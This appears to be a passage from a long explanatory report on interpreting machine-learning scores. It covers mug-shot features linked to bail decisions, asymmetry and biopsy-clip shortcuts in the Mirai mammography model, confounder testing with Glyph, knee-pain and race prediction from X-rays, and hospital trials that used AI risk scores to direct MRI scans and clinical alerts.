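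The economists then repeated the procedure to find a second feature. They trained a new network on pairs of defendants with matching grooming, one jailed and one released, so that grooming could no longer help it predict who was jailed. Of the 52 people who saw the new morphs, about 22% described a wider, rounder or fuller face, which the economists call "heavy-faced". Other raters scored real photographs for this feature, and their scores also matched the network's predictions.

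### How much the two features matter

Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The last row shows them after adjusting for age, sex, race, skin tone, four facial impressions known from psychology, lay people's guesses about the judge's decision, and the other new feature.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
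|---|---:|---:|
| Difference in jailing between top and bottom quarter | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Drop in jailing for a rise of one standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| The same drop after the adjustments | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The evidence linking heavy-facedness to release is much firmer than the evidence for grooming, though the article presents both links as holding after adjustments of this kind. The adjustments leave the association with heavy-facedness almost unchanged, but they halve the association with grooming, which then narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

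### Had anyone noticed before?

The network's scores could simply have reflected known prejudices. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected ratings of skin tone and of four impressions studied in psychology: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. These ratings, together with age, sex, race and lay guesses, explained 22% of the variation in the scores, and sex accounted for most of that. Adjusting for all of them weakened the link between the score and actual jailing by only 11%.

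The lay guesses were meant to cover anything that people sense but cannot put into words. Participants saw pairs of real mug shots, matched for sex, race and approximate age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

Lawyers who see judges at work might know more, so the economists also questioned fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, the staff mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance except race. They then made 360 guesses from pairs of real mug shots. Afterwards, a few mentioned grooming, and one described something like a heavy face.

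The practitioners' guesses were about as accurate as the network's predictions. Each accounted for about 1.7% of the variation in these decisions, and together they accounted for 3.4%, so they overlapped very little. People with experience of the courts seem to have seen something in the photographs that the network missed. This result is encouraging for human review, but it comes from fifteen people, none of them judges.

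Being new to fifteen practitioners is also a modest standard of novelty. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a harder test for tools that look for the causes of an AI model's behaviour. The researchers gave other models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour they tried, the cause the tool had found was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Grooming could easily appear in a list of five aspects of appearance that might sway a judge, but a fuller face seems much harder to guess.

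### Does grooming change the decision?

Defendants who look untidy may differ from others in ways that judges have good reason to consider. The economists had people rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and poverty, then adjusted for those ratings and for drug arrests. Both features still predicted jailing. But a stranger's impression of someone's mental health from a photograph is much less reliable than a medical record. Judges also hear the police account of the arrest, which the researchers did not have. If the police report finding a man drunk and sleeping outdoors, that could explain both the jail order and the untidy photograph.

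The differences in the table do not account for the charge or the criminal record either, so some of the advantage of well-groomed defendants could come from lighter records. But if earlier judges were harsher on the same untidy defendant, the record already contains part of the effect, and adjusting for it would hide that part. *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, by Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, discusses the general objection that judges' discretion shapes many of the legal factors that researchers control for.

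Separating grooming from race is difficult for a related reason. Grooming ratings were correlated with skin tone, and the economists had to hold both constant when they looked for the second feature. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that causal studies of perceived race depend on assumptions about what race is, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions. If raters judge grooming partly by hairstyles they associate with race, statistically adjusting for race will not fully separate the two.

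An experiment avoids most of these problems. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked online participants to play the judge and randomly assigned charges, criminal records and morphed faces. Participants were more likely to choose jail for less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. The effects were small, about equal to raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 or 6 percentile points.

Real judges may react differently from lay participants. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. In that experiment, a legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not the students who took part. This makes it more plausible that appearance affects judges too, but it also suggests that lay participants should not be used to estimate the size of the effect.

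Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that only a field experiment could settle the question, and they suggest some designs. In Chicago, defendants have appeared on a screen while everyone else was in the courtroom, so researchers could vary the screen's size to see whether appearance matters less on a small one. They could also improve some defendants' grooming before the hearing. Software can now make such changes in a picture instead. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) describes how to produce pairs of photographs that differ only in one chosen feature, such as a smile. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the legality of altering a live court video would probably be unclear.

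### What still has no name

The two new features and all the known ones explain 27% of the variation in the network's scores, up from 22% before the procedure began. Some of the remaining 73% is probably error unrelated to judges, but much of it is not. After adjustment for the known features, a 10-point rise in the score was associated with a 6.2-point rise in jailing, and adding the two new features reduced this only to 5.8 points. As with the slurred heartbeat, people identified only a small part of the pattern.

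Ludwig and Mullainathan say that further rounds could reveal more features, but they acknowledge that even with more rounds, participants can only name things they already have a concept for. They suggested that language models might eventually do the naming. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review that describes their procedure, still treats this as an open question.

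### Testing the result elsewhere

The main findings held up when the economists tested them on data they had set aside until the end. But every case came from one county, and judges elsewhere may react to different things.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, using court records and small decision trees that anyone can read. On similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The Charlotte network learned from many judges' decisions together, so its pattern may be an average of some judges who react strongly to grooming and others who ignore it.

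Because the trees were readable, the researchers could also use them to review individual cases. For each magistrate, they collected all the trees that fitted the decisions well and looked for cases that every one of those trees got wrong, which made up between 2% and 33% of the magistrate's cases. They then read the hearing records for a sample of these cases and found an explanation for each surprising decision: a data error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. The model that led reviewers to these fixable problems was much simpler than a deep network.

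The trees are somewhat less accurate than they look. They matched 75 to 100% of each magistrate's decisions, but only after Manchanda and colleagues set aside the cases that no tree could explain. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would also match most decisions. Reading hearing records would probably not reveal a magistrate's reaction to a defendant's face, because the magistrate is unlikely to mention it.

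### Could someone use the model to score faces?

Someone could build such a product from public material, since the sheriff's office posts mug shots online and the economists have deposited their data in a public archive. A court that used it would be jailing people partly for looking untidy, even though the seller could truthfully say that the score predicts recorded rearrests in Charlotte.

Others are also interested in scoring faces. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticises a group of economists who estimate personality from one photograph and use it to predict education and careers. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) uses prisoners' mug shots to audit how four openly available models that read both images and text handle bail decisions. Users can ask such general-purpose models for a judgement about a face without training a network.

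Very high accuracy in this area should make a buyer suspicious. One paper criticised in *The Criminality From Face Illusion* reported that a network could tell criminals from other people with 97% accuracy. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) shows how easily such a figure can arise. Its researchers asked an image model to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal, and could tell the two sets apart about 97% of the time. The model had been adding police placards and mug-shot backgrounds to the "criminal" pictures, so they rewrote the instructions to forbid this. The Charlotte study, with a far less impressive AUC of 0.625, largely avoids this problem because all its pictures are mug shots from one sheriff's office with the same grey background.

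A judge reviewing such a score would have trouble correcting it. The judge sees the same face, and the score predicts how judges tend to react to that face, so the judge would often agree with the score even when it was wrong about the defendant's risk.

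## Mammograms and X-rays: what radiologists could and could not find in the scores

Mirai is a deep-learning risk score that estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within each of the next five years. It learned from recorded cancers, rather than from judges' decisions as the Charlotte network did, so it could in principle reveal something about breast tissue. Unlike the heart team, its developers have released the trained network, and other researchers have been examining how it works.

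A screening examination consists of four X-rays, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes how Mirai processes them. An encoder turns each X-ray into a grid of numbers, a second part combines the four grids, a third estimates known risk factors, and a last layer estimates the risk of breast cancer for each year. The developers trained it on 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

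Mirai's accuracy varies from place to place. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. (The concordance index is similar to the AUC but also accounts for when each cancer appeared.) *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of only 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women.

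### The mirrored mammograms

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found their first clue when they ran Mirai on public collections that had mammograms of only one breast. Mirai needs both sides, so they filled in the missing breast with a mirror image, and Mirai scored every patient as low-risk. When they then mirrored mammograms from complete examinations, the scores were low again, even for patients with visible lesions that needed follow-up.

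When the researchers changed the input so that the two breasts were perfectly symmetrical, Mirai's score changed. This is good evidence that Mirai depends on differences between the left and right breast, but it isn't conclusive, because Mirai's training data included no perfectly symmetrical pairs and networks can behave oddly on unfamiliar input.

*STA-Risk* (2025) reports that doctors already recognise left-right asymmetry as a marker of breast cancer risk, and that subtle differences between the breasts often appear before an obvious lesion. Donnelly and colleagues therefore learned something about Mirai rather than about breast cancer, whereas the slurred heartbeat may be new to cardiology.

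To find out how far asymmetry alone could go, they built a simplified copy called AsymMirai. It keeps Mirai's encoder and replaces all the later layers with a comparison. At each position, it measures how much the encoder's numbers for the left breast differ from those for the right. It then finds the small window, about a twenty-fifth of the picture, where the difference is largest. It does this for both angles and averages the results:

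score = ½ (largest difference from above + largest difference at an angle)

A radiologist can see each window as a red box on the mammogram. The box marks the exact place that produced the score, which a saliency map does not do.

### How much of Mirai the asymmetry explains

The study used 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University in Atlanta. Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on some of these patients and compared it with Mirai on a separate group of 16,314. The last column of the table shows AsymMirai's gain over chance (AUC minus 0.5) divided by Mirai's.

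| Cancer within | AsymMirai's AUC | Mirai's AUC | Share of Mirai's gain over chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 | 85% |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 | 76% |

Mirai performed clearly better than the other model at all three horizons in a statistical test that accounts for both models having scored the same patients. Donnelly and colleagues call the two models' performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but comparing the intervals doesn't take the shared patients into account.

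The last column also overstates how much of Mirai the researchers explained, because two scores can predict about equally well while flagging different people. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Where the models disagree, the researchers can conclude only that asymmetry is not the whole explanation.

Radiologists can only partly interpret even the explained half. AsymMirai still uses Mirai's encoder, so it compares the two breasts using numbers whose meaning nobody has identified. The red box marks where the breasts differ most by those numbers, but the radiologist has to work out what the difference is and whether it matters.

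AsymMirai's boxes can still help in case review. Donnelly and colleagues show three patients whom AsymMirai scored as moderate or high risk but who did not develop cancer. In the first patient, an implant was visible in the image of one breast but not in the matching image of the other. The second patient's breast was badly positioned, and the third had harmless calcium deposits. In each case, the box pointed to the cause of the false alarm. Mirai also scored the second and third patients high, at the 84th and 95th percentiles, but its output did not show why. A radiologist with the boxes could discount a false alarm much as a judge can discount points on the Public Safety Assessment. However, the researchers picked these examples themselves and did not test whether radiologists make better decisions with the boxes.

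In some patients, the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next, and for 183 of them AsymMirai reached a three-year AUC of 0.92. That figure is fragile because it depends on about five patients with cancer. A stable box was mostly a sign of low risk. Most of these patients had breasts that had hardly changed, and only 0.9% of the group developed cancer, compared with 2.6% of all patients. The researchers had expected a stable box to mark an abnormality that would later become a tumour, and in some cases it did.

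Later developers have built asymmetry into their models from the start. *Mammo-FM* (2025) trains a model based on AsymMirai's design both to predict cancers and to imitate Mirai's scores. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) adds an estimate of how old each breast looks and predicts which breast will develop the cancer. It had higher AUCs than the released versions of Mirai and AsymMirai at all five horizons in two mammogram datasets. Even a complete explanation of Mirai would therefore not explain newer, more accurate scores.

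### Early tumours or future ones

Mirai is meant to predict future cancers, but some of its success may come from detecting tumours that already exist. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* (Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 3,386 women in the English screening programme, half of whom had cancer. Each woman had two mammograms, one from the examination that found her cancer (or the matching examination if she had none) and one from three years earlier, when radiologists had found nothing.

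Mirai's AUC was 0.89 on the later mammograms and 0.67 on the earlier ones. Three other networks, trained only to detect existing cancers, reached 0.59 to 0.63 on the earlier mammograms. Networks that were better at detection also tended to be better at prediction. On the earlier mammograms, Mirai did better for cancers that were 30 millimetres or larger when found (0.74) than for those under 10 millimetres (0.64). Large tumours are more likely to have been present three years before.

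Santeramo and colleagues conclude that Mirai is finding early signs of cancer, but they mention that it may instead be responding to a change spread throughout the breast. They did not check whether the tumours later appeared in the suspicious areas on the earlier mammograms, which would have helped decide between the two explanations. If the first is right, it makes sense to follow a high score with further examination now, such as an additional scan. Hospitals have since run trials of this approach.

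### Sorting breast tissue by the network's own codes

In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026), Jia, Xu and colleagues at New York University looked for other patterns in Mirai, using 72,268 examinations from 47,174 patients.

1. Cut each mammogram into square patches, 224 pixels wide, and discard patches that are almost entirely background.
2. Run each remaining patch through Mirai's encoder to get its numerical code.
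3. Group patches with similar codes into clusters. One patch can belong partly to several clusters.
4. Calculate what share of each mammogram's tissue belongs to each cluster.
5. Fit a regression that uses these shares to predict whether the patient will develop cancer within five years.
6. Look at typical patches from the clusters that raise the predicted risk most.

The fifth step uses logistic regression, which has this general form:

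log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …

Here p is the probability of cancer, s₁ is the share of tissue in the first cluster, and b₁ is that cluster's weight. If a cluster with a weight of 2 grows from 5% to 15% of the tissue, the right-hand side rises by 0.2, which raises the odds of cancer by about 22%. Because the shares add up to 100%, a cluster that grows must replace other tissue, and its weight only describes how it compares with the tissue it replaces.

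The method suits pattern review because it collects thousands of similar patches from many patients, while a saliency map covers one image at a time. Unlike morphing, it shows reviewers only real tissue.

Several of the high-risk clusters made medical sense. Some contained dense glandular tissue, and others had fine strands resembling architectural distortion, a pulling-together of tissue that radiologists already treat as suspicious. Two more contained scattered specks of calcium. Measurements of the patches supported these impressions, showing that high-risk tissue was more varied in texture than low-risk tissue.

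High-risk patches were also more common in dense breasts and in older patients, and density and age are both known risk factors. Jia and colleagues state that the local patterns add information beyond overall density. This may be true, but the comparisons they report do not control for density.

Two further high-risk clusters, however, consisted mainly of patches showing biopsy clips or skin markers.

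### Why a biopsy clip is a shortcut

A biopsy clip is a tiny piece of metal that a doctor leaves in the breast to mark where they took a tissue sample. Skin markers are small stickers that staff place before the X-ray, for example over a mole or a scar.

A clip can predict cancer because it shows that an earlier doctor saw something suspicious enough to sample, and patients with such a history may have a higher risk on average. A score that uses this shortcut can predict correctly, but its prediction comes from the earlier doctor's suspicion instead of the tissue's appearance, which the score is supposed to measure.

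A radiologist who knows about the biopsy might count it a second time when reviewing the case. The score might also fail at a hospital where doctors take more biopsies or seldom leave clips. If two women have identical tissue but only one could afford the biopsy, the other may get a lower score.

*SHORTKIT-ML* lists known cases of similar shortcuts in X-rays, including networks that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so such a network does best on patients who have already been diagnosed. In another case, the scanner's identity perfectly predicted the hip-fracture labels. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) compares an American and a British collection of mammograms. The small labels that identify each view are bright with text in one collection and dim without text in the other. A network trained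 on both could learn to tell the collections apart by these labels and, if cancer is more common in one of them, use the labels to predict cancer.

A reviewer who finds a clip cluster should first check whether clips raise the score. The New York study does not establish that they do. Its regression predicted the patients' cancers rather than Mirai's scores, and it used only Mirai's encoder, so the later layers might not use the clip information at all. Jia and colleagues report no test in which they removed the clips.

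Such a test would be fairly simple. The reviewer could erase the clips from a few hundred mammograms, add clips to a few hundred others, and run all of them through Mirai again. *RoentMod* applies this idea to chest X-rays. It used a generative model to add one disease to a normal X-ray and found that existing networks also raised their scores for other diseases.

If the clips do raise the score, the developers should next measure how well the score works for patients without clips. They could then retrain the network with the clips hidden and enter past biopsies as a separate, visible factor. Until they do, radiologists should know not to add extra risk for a past biopsy. They also shouldn't dismiss a flag just because the image contains a clip, since the earlier suspicion may have been justified.

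### Glyph and the problem of confounders

Reviewers need a way to sort the candidate patterns that clustering produces. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, describe a system that produces many more patterns and tests each one for confounders, outside factors that drive both the pattern and the outcome. They used abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory tests from 41,628 patients, not mammograms, but the method could work on any network's codes.

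Glyph starts with general-purpose medical networks that turn each scan, report or set of tests into a list of numbers. Each number usually mixes several medical facts, so Glyph trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one patient. This makes each feature more likely to stand for a single recognisable thing, such as an enlarged spleen. An automated step then proposes a description of each feature by contrasting cases.

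The system found 4,285 features and tested each against 141 diagnoses that patients might receive one to four years after the scan, for a total of 604,185 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce about 30,000 apparent links, so Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of pairs. They also kept only features associated with higher risk, and 4,463 links remained. Of these, 74% were replicated at a second site.

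Many of these links were still misleading. One feature corresponded to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and appeared to predict liver cancer, but cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, can cause both. The invented figures below illustrate this for 10,000 patients.

| Later liver cancer | With fluid | Without fluid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with cirrhosis | 30 of 600 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
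| Patients without cirrhosis | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 43 of 8,600 (0.5%) |
| All patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 63 of 9,000 (0.7%) |

Patients with fluid get liver cancer more than four times as often as patients without it. But when patients with and without cirrhosis are considered separately, fluid makes no difference in either group. The whole link exists because most patients with fluid have cirrhosis.

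Glyph makes this kind of comparison for many factors at once. For each link between a feature and a diagnosis, it adjusts for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use and smoking, plus ten other features closely related to the one being tested. It does this with double machine learning. One model predicts the feature from the other factors, a second predicts the diagnosis from the same factors, and the system checks whether the two models' prediction errors are correlated.

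Only 1,198 of the 4,463 links (27%) remained. Ascites lost 54 of its 68 links (79%), including nine of its ten links to liver diseases, while the feature for cirrhosis kept six of its nine. The loss for ascites was not far above the average of 73%, so reviewers should expect most candidate patterns from such a system to lose a similar share of their links.

A confounded pattern can still be useful for prediction. In the invented example, people with the fluid are at higher risk, but draining it would not prevent liver cancer. Holland and colleagues note more generally that a risk score may identify the right patients without showing how to reduce their risk.

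Some of the remaining features look promising. One imaging feature kept 52 of its 96 links, across all eleven disease groups. It often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither this nor the liver conditions the team checked could explain its links, and nobody has worked out what it is. People identified another feature, linked to later sepsis, by looking at the scans, which showed severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Radiologists had not consistently mentioned these in their reports.

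The automatic adjustment can also miss related findings. An enlarged spleen remained linked to liver cancer after this adjustment, but the link weakened when the team specifically adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings. The results also depend on the rule for choosing which related features to adjust for. Some diagnoses may have entered the records late, so a feature that seems to predict a disease may be detecting one the patient already has.

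The clip cluster in Mirai would be a good candidate for the same analysis. If its link with cancer disappeared once researchers adjusted for past biopsies, they would know that the clip was only a proxy for the patient's history.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Two older studies found patterns in X-rays that nobody could name. The first, published in 2021 by a team that included Obermeyer and Mullainathan, dealt with knee arthritis. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain might have come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade might have missed something inside it. Researchers had developed the standard grading system decades earlier in white British populations.

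To test the second explanation, the team trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of radiologists' grades, because a network trained to copy the grades would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. The team trained it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 from other patients.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Among patients with the same standard grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. This suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a physical cause visible in the X-ray.

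Even among patients of the same race, the network's score predicted pain better than the standard grade did. This suggests that the network was not just recognising a patient's race and predicting more pain for Black patients. Networks trained on diverse patients accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade, compared with 2.3 times as much for a network trained without Black patients.

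If doctors had used the network's score instead of the grade to decide whose arthritis was severe, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would have risen from 11% to 22%. These figures come from a simulation, not from surgeons' actual decisions.

The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used. The standard grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in its score, leaving the rest unexplained. A surgeon who disagreed with the score would have had no specific feature to check.

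A later study gives another reason for caution. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays from the same national collection to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that their saliency maps were spurious. Diet has no plausible effect on how a knee looks, but it could correlate with region or background, which could correlate with the clinic and its equipment.

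The pain study is better supported, because knee damage is an obvious cause of knee pain and the team looked for clues specific to one recruitment site and found none. Still, the bean result shows that these X-rays can reveal a lot about a patient besides the state of the joint. The pain score needs testing on X-rays from elsewhere, as its developers said.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, and 0.81 on mammograms.

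The team then tried to find the cue. Body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density and age together gave 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65 on chest X-rays. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, hardly affected the networks' performance. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, to the point where the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray.

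Since then, other researchers have identified several partial cues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race can be predicted from how many pixels have each shade of grey, regardless of where they are. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts alone are enough. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way staff take the picture also matters. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* used generated images and pointed instead to how clearly the ribs and other bones stand out. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes most of the networks' success to non-biological confounders.

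Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between machines cannot fully explain the result. The result does not extend equally to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted race less well from heart ultrasound, did not transfer reliably to another institution, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

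A network that can predict race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose chest diseases, froze it, and tested how well a small added layer could predict race from its codes. The AUC was about 0.64, far below that of networks trained to recognise race. They also summarise earlier work in which codes from diagnostic networks predicted race about as well as codes from a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training added little information about race. MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the networks that best predicted demographic traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, but this correlation does not establish that the networks used race.

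Removing information about race is difficult when it is spread over the whole image. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On data from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnosis stayed almost as accurate. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis noticeably worse.

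In the Emory data, Mirai's three-year AUC was 0.77 for white patients and 0.69 for African American patients. The main reason may be that African Americans made up less than 4% of Mirai's training data but 42% of the Emory patients, though the network could also be responding to something correlated with race. A radiologist can't see that cue in a mammogram or tell whether it raises or lowers the score, so finding the gap requires pattern review, which only a hospital that records patients' race can do.

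## Hospital trials in which a score told clinicians where to look

Obermeyer suggested using the heart model's score only to decide who gets further tests. Researchers in Sweden, Taiwan and the United States have used deep-learning scores similarly in hospitals, to choose who got an extra scan, a faster answer, a second radiologist or closer attention from a doctor. The benefit depends partly on how much independent information the further examination provides.

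### MRI scans after a normal mammogram

Around 30% of cancers in women who attend breast screening are interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a normal mammogram and before the next planned one. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds many tumours that mammograms miss, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used a risk score to select women for MRI.

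Strand (2026), a report by the trial's leader, includes the trial's first published results. The team used software called AISmartDensity to score 59,354 women whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal. The software combines three networks. One estimates the woman's underlying risk, another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for suspicious signs. The team invited the women with the highest 6.9% of scores, and 1,315 agreed to take part. It randomly assigned 663 to an MRI scan and 652 to ordinary screening.

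In the MRI group, 559 women had the scan. Radiologists cleared 464 and called back the other 95. Biopsies found cancer in 36 women and harmless tissue in 35. The remaining 24 needed follow-up scans instead of a biopsy, mostly because doctors could not find the spot again on ultrasound. The scans therefore found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 women scanned, or about one in 16.

The radiologists did not need to know why a woman had a high score. In 16 of the 36 cancers, the underlying-risk or hidden-tumour network gave a higher score than the network that detects signs of cancer. A radiologist who re-examined one of those mammograms for what the software had detected might have found nothing and dismissed the flag. In some other cases, the mammogram showed subtle signs in hindsight, and the team plans to test whether radiologists would have caught them on a second look.

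### Was the score better than breast density?

An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, because dense tissue hides tumours and raises the risk of cancer. Strand's team describes its own method as nearly four times as efficient.

| | ScreenTrustMRI | DENSE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women selected by | Risk score | Breast density |
| Age range | Mostly 40–74 | 50–75 |
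| Cancers per 1,000 MRI scans | 64.4 | 16.5 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 37.9% | 17.4% |

The team acknowledges that it can compare the two methods only across separate trials. The score is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the difference. The trials differed in country, age group, radiologists and screening programme. Only about a third of the invited Swedish women took part, and they may have had more reason to worry about cancer than those who declined.

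Still, the gap is large. Even the lower end of the Swedish figure's confidence interval (46.8 to 88.1 cancers per 1,000 scans) is almost three times the Dutch figure. The two methods also choose mostly different women. Only 682 of the 4,103 women with very high scores had extremely dense breasts, so a density rule would have excluded the other 83%. The trial did not scan another 4,833 women who had extremely dense breasts but not a very high score. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to use both in the same population.

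### Did the scans prevent late diagnoses?

AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers.

ScreenTrustMRI's researchers followed the women for 27 months and published the main result in The Lancet on 30 November 2026. They counted "early detection failures", which are interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 26.1 per 1,000 women without supplemental MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. In groups of about 650, this is roughly 17 women compared with 3.

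The outcome probably leaves out cancers that the MRI scans found. Three of those had already spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 millimetres or more, so counting them would have given more than 3 cases. If they were left out, a large tumour counted as a failure when a later mammogram found it but not when the MRI did, which would exaggerate the fivefold difference. The drop in interval cancers is stronger evidence because it does not depend on tumour size. Hall reports 19.4 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, which is most of the difference between the groups.

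Every woman in the randomised groups had a high score, so the trial directly tested MRI for flagged women, not the score. The best evidence for the score comes from the women it rated as low-risk. Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that just under 3 per 1,000 of them had a delayed diagnosis with ordinary screening. MRI could therefore have prevented at most 3 delayed diagnoses per 1,000 low-risk women, compared with about 21 per 1,000 flagged women.

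Nobody yet knows whether the scans save lives. Gudmundsson also notes that the software has no regulatory approval for clinical use. The team developed it in-house and trained it only on images from one manufacturer's machines, so other hospitals would need to test it themselves.

### An alert that gave no diagnosis

Doctors in a Taiwanese trial received a much vaguer warning than the Swedish radiologists, whose MRI scans showed them where to look for a specific disease. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used a network that analyzes a heart tracing to estimate how likely the patient is to die. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in emergency departments and hospital wards. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to the alert system or ordinary care.

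The system flagged scores above the 95th percentile, a threshold the researchers had taken from earlier work on a broader population. About 10% of the hospital patients exceeded it because they were sicker than that population. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* gives the wording of the alert, which warned the doctor that the tracing indicated a high risk of mortality and asked them to "intensively attend to patient's conditions". The alert linked to the tracing and the network's prediction but did not recommend a test or treatment.

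Chin Lin, one of the researchers, told the American Heart Association's news service that the team had asked doctors to take the alerts seriously and decide on the care themselves (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). The trial therefore did not test whether doctors could tell good alerts from bad ones.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' death rates over time, was 0.83, meaning the rate was about 17% lower with alerts. The confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small. Among patients with high-risk tracings, the hazard ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.90.

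This works out to about 100 alerts and 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If the whole benefit came through the alerts, doctors prevented one death for about every 14 alerts. That is a large effect for a text message, so it is important to know what the doctors did differently.

### Why did fewer patients die?

Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than high-risk patients in the control group. Lin and colleagues report that 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with alerts and 2.4% without, but the hazard ratio's confidence interval is very wide (0.01 to 0.56). Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about 2 fewer cardiac deaths per 100 flagged patients, so the reduction in cardiac deaths probably accounts for less than half of the total benefit. The score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, and the researchers say they have not yet established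 exactly how the alerts reduced mortality.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who took no part in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit might have come from doctors spending more time with some patients and doing more tests. The score rose with a patient's age, heart rate and early warning score, a standard summary of vital signs. Perhaps doctors would have saved as many lives by using a simpler rule to choose the patients. Researchers could test this by adding a third group in which the same message went out for patients with high early warning scores.

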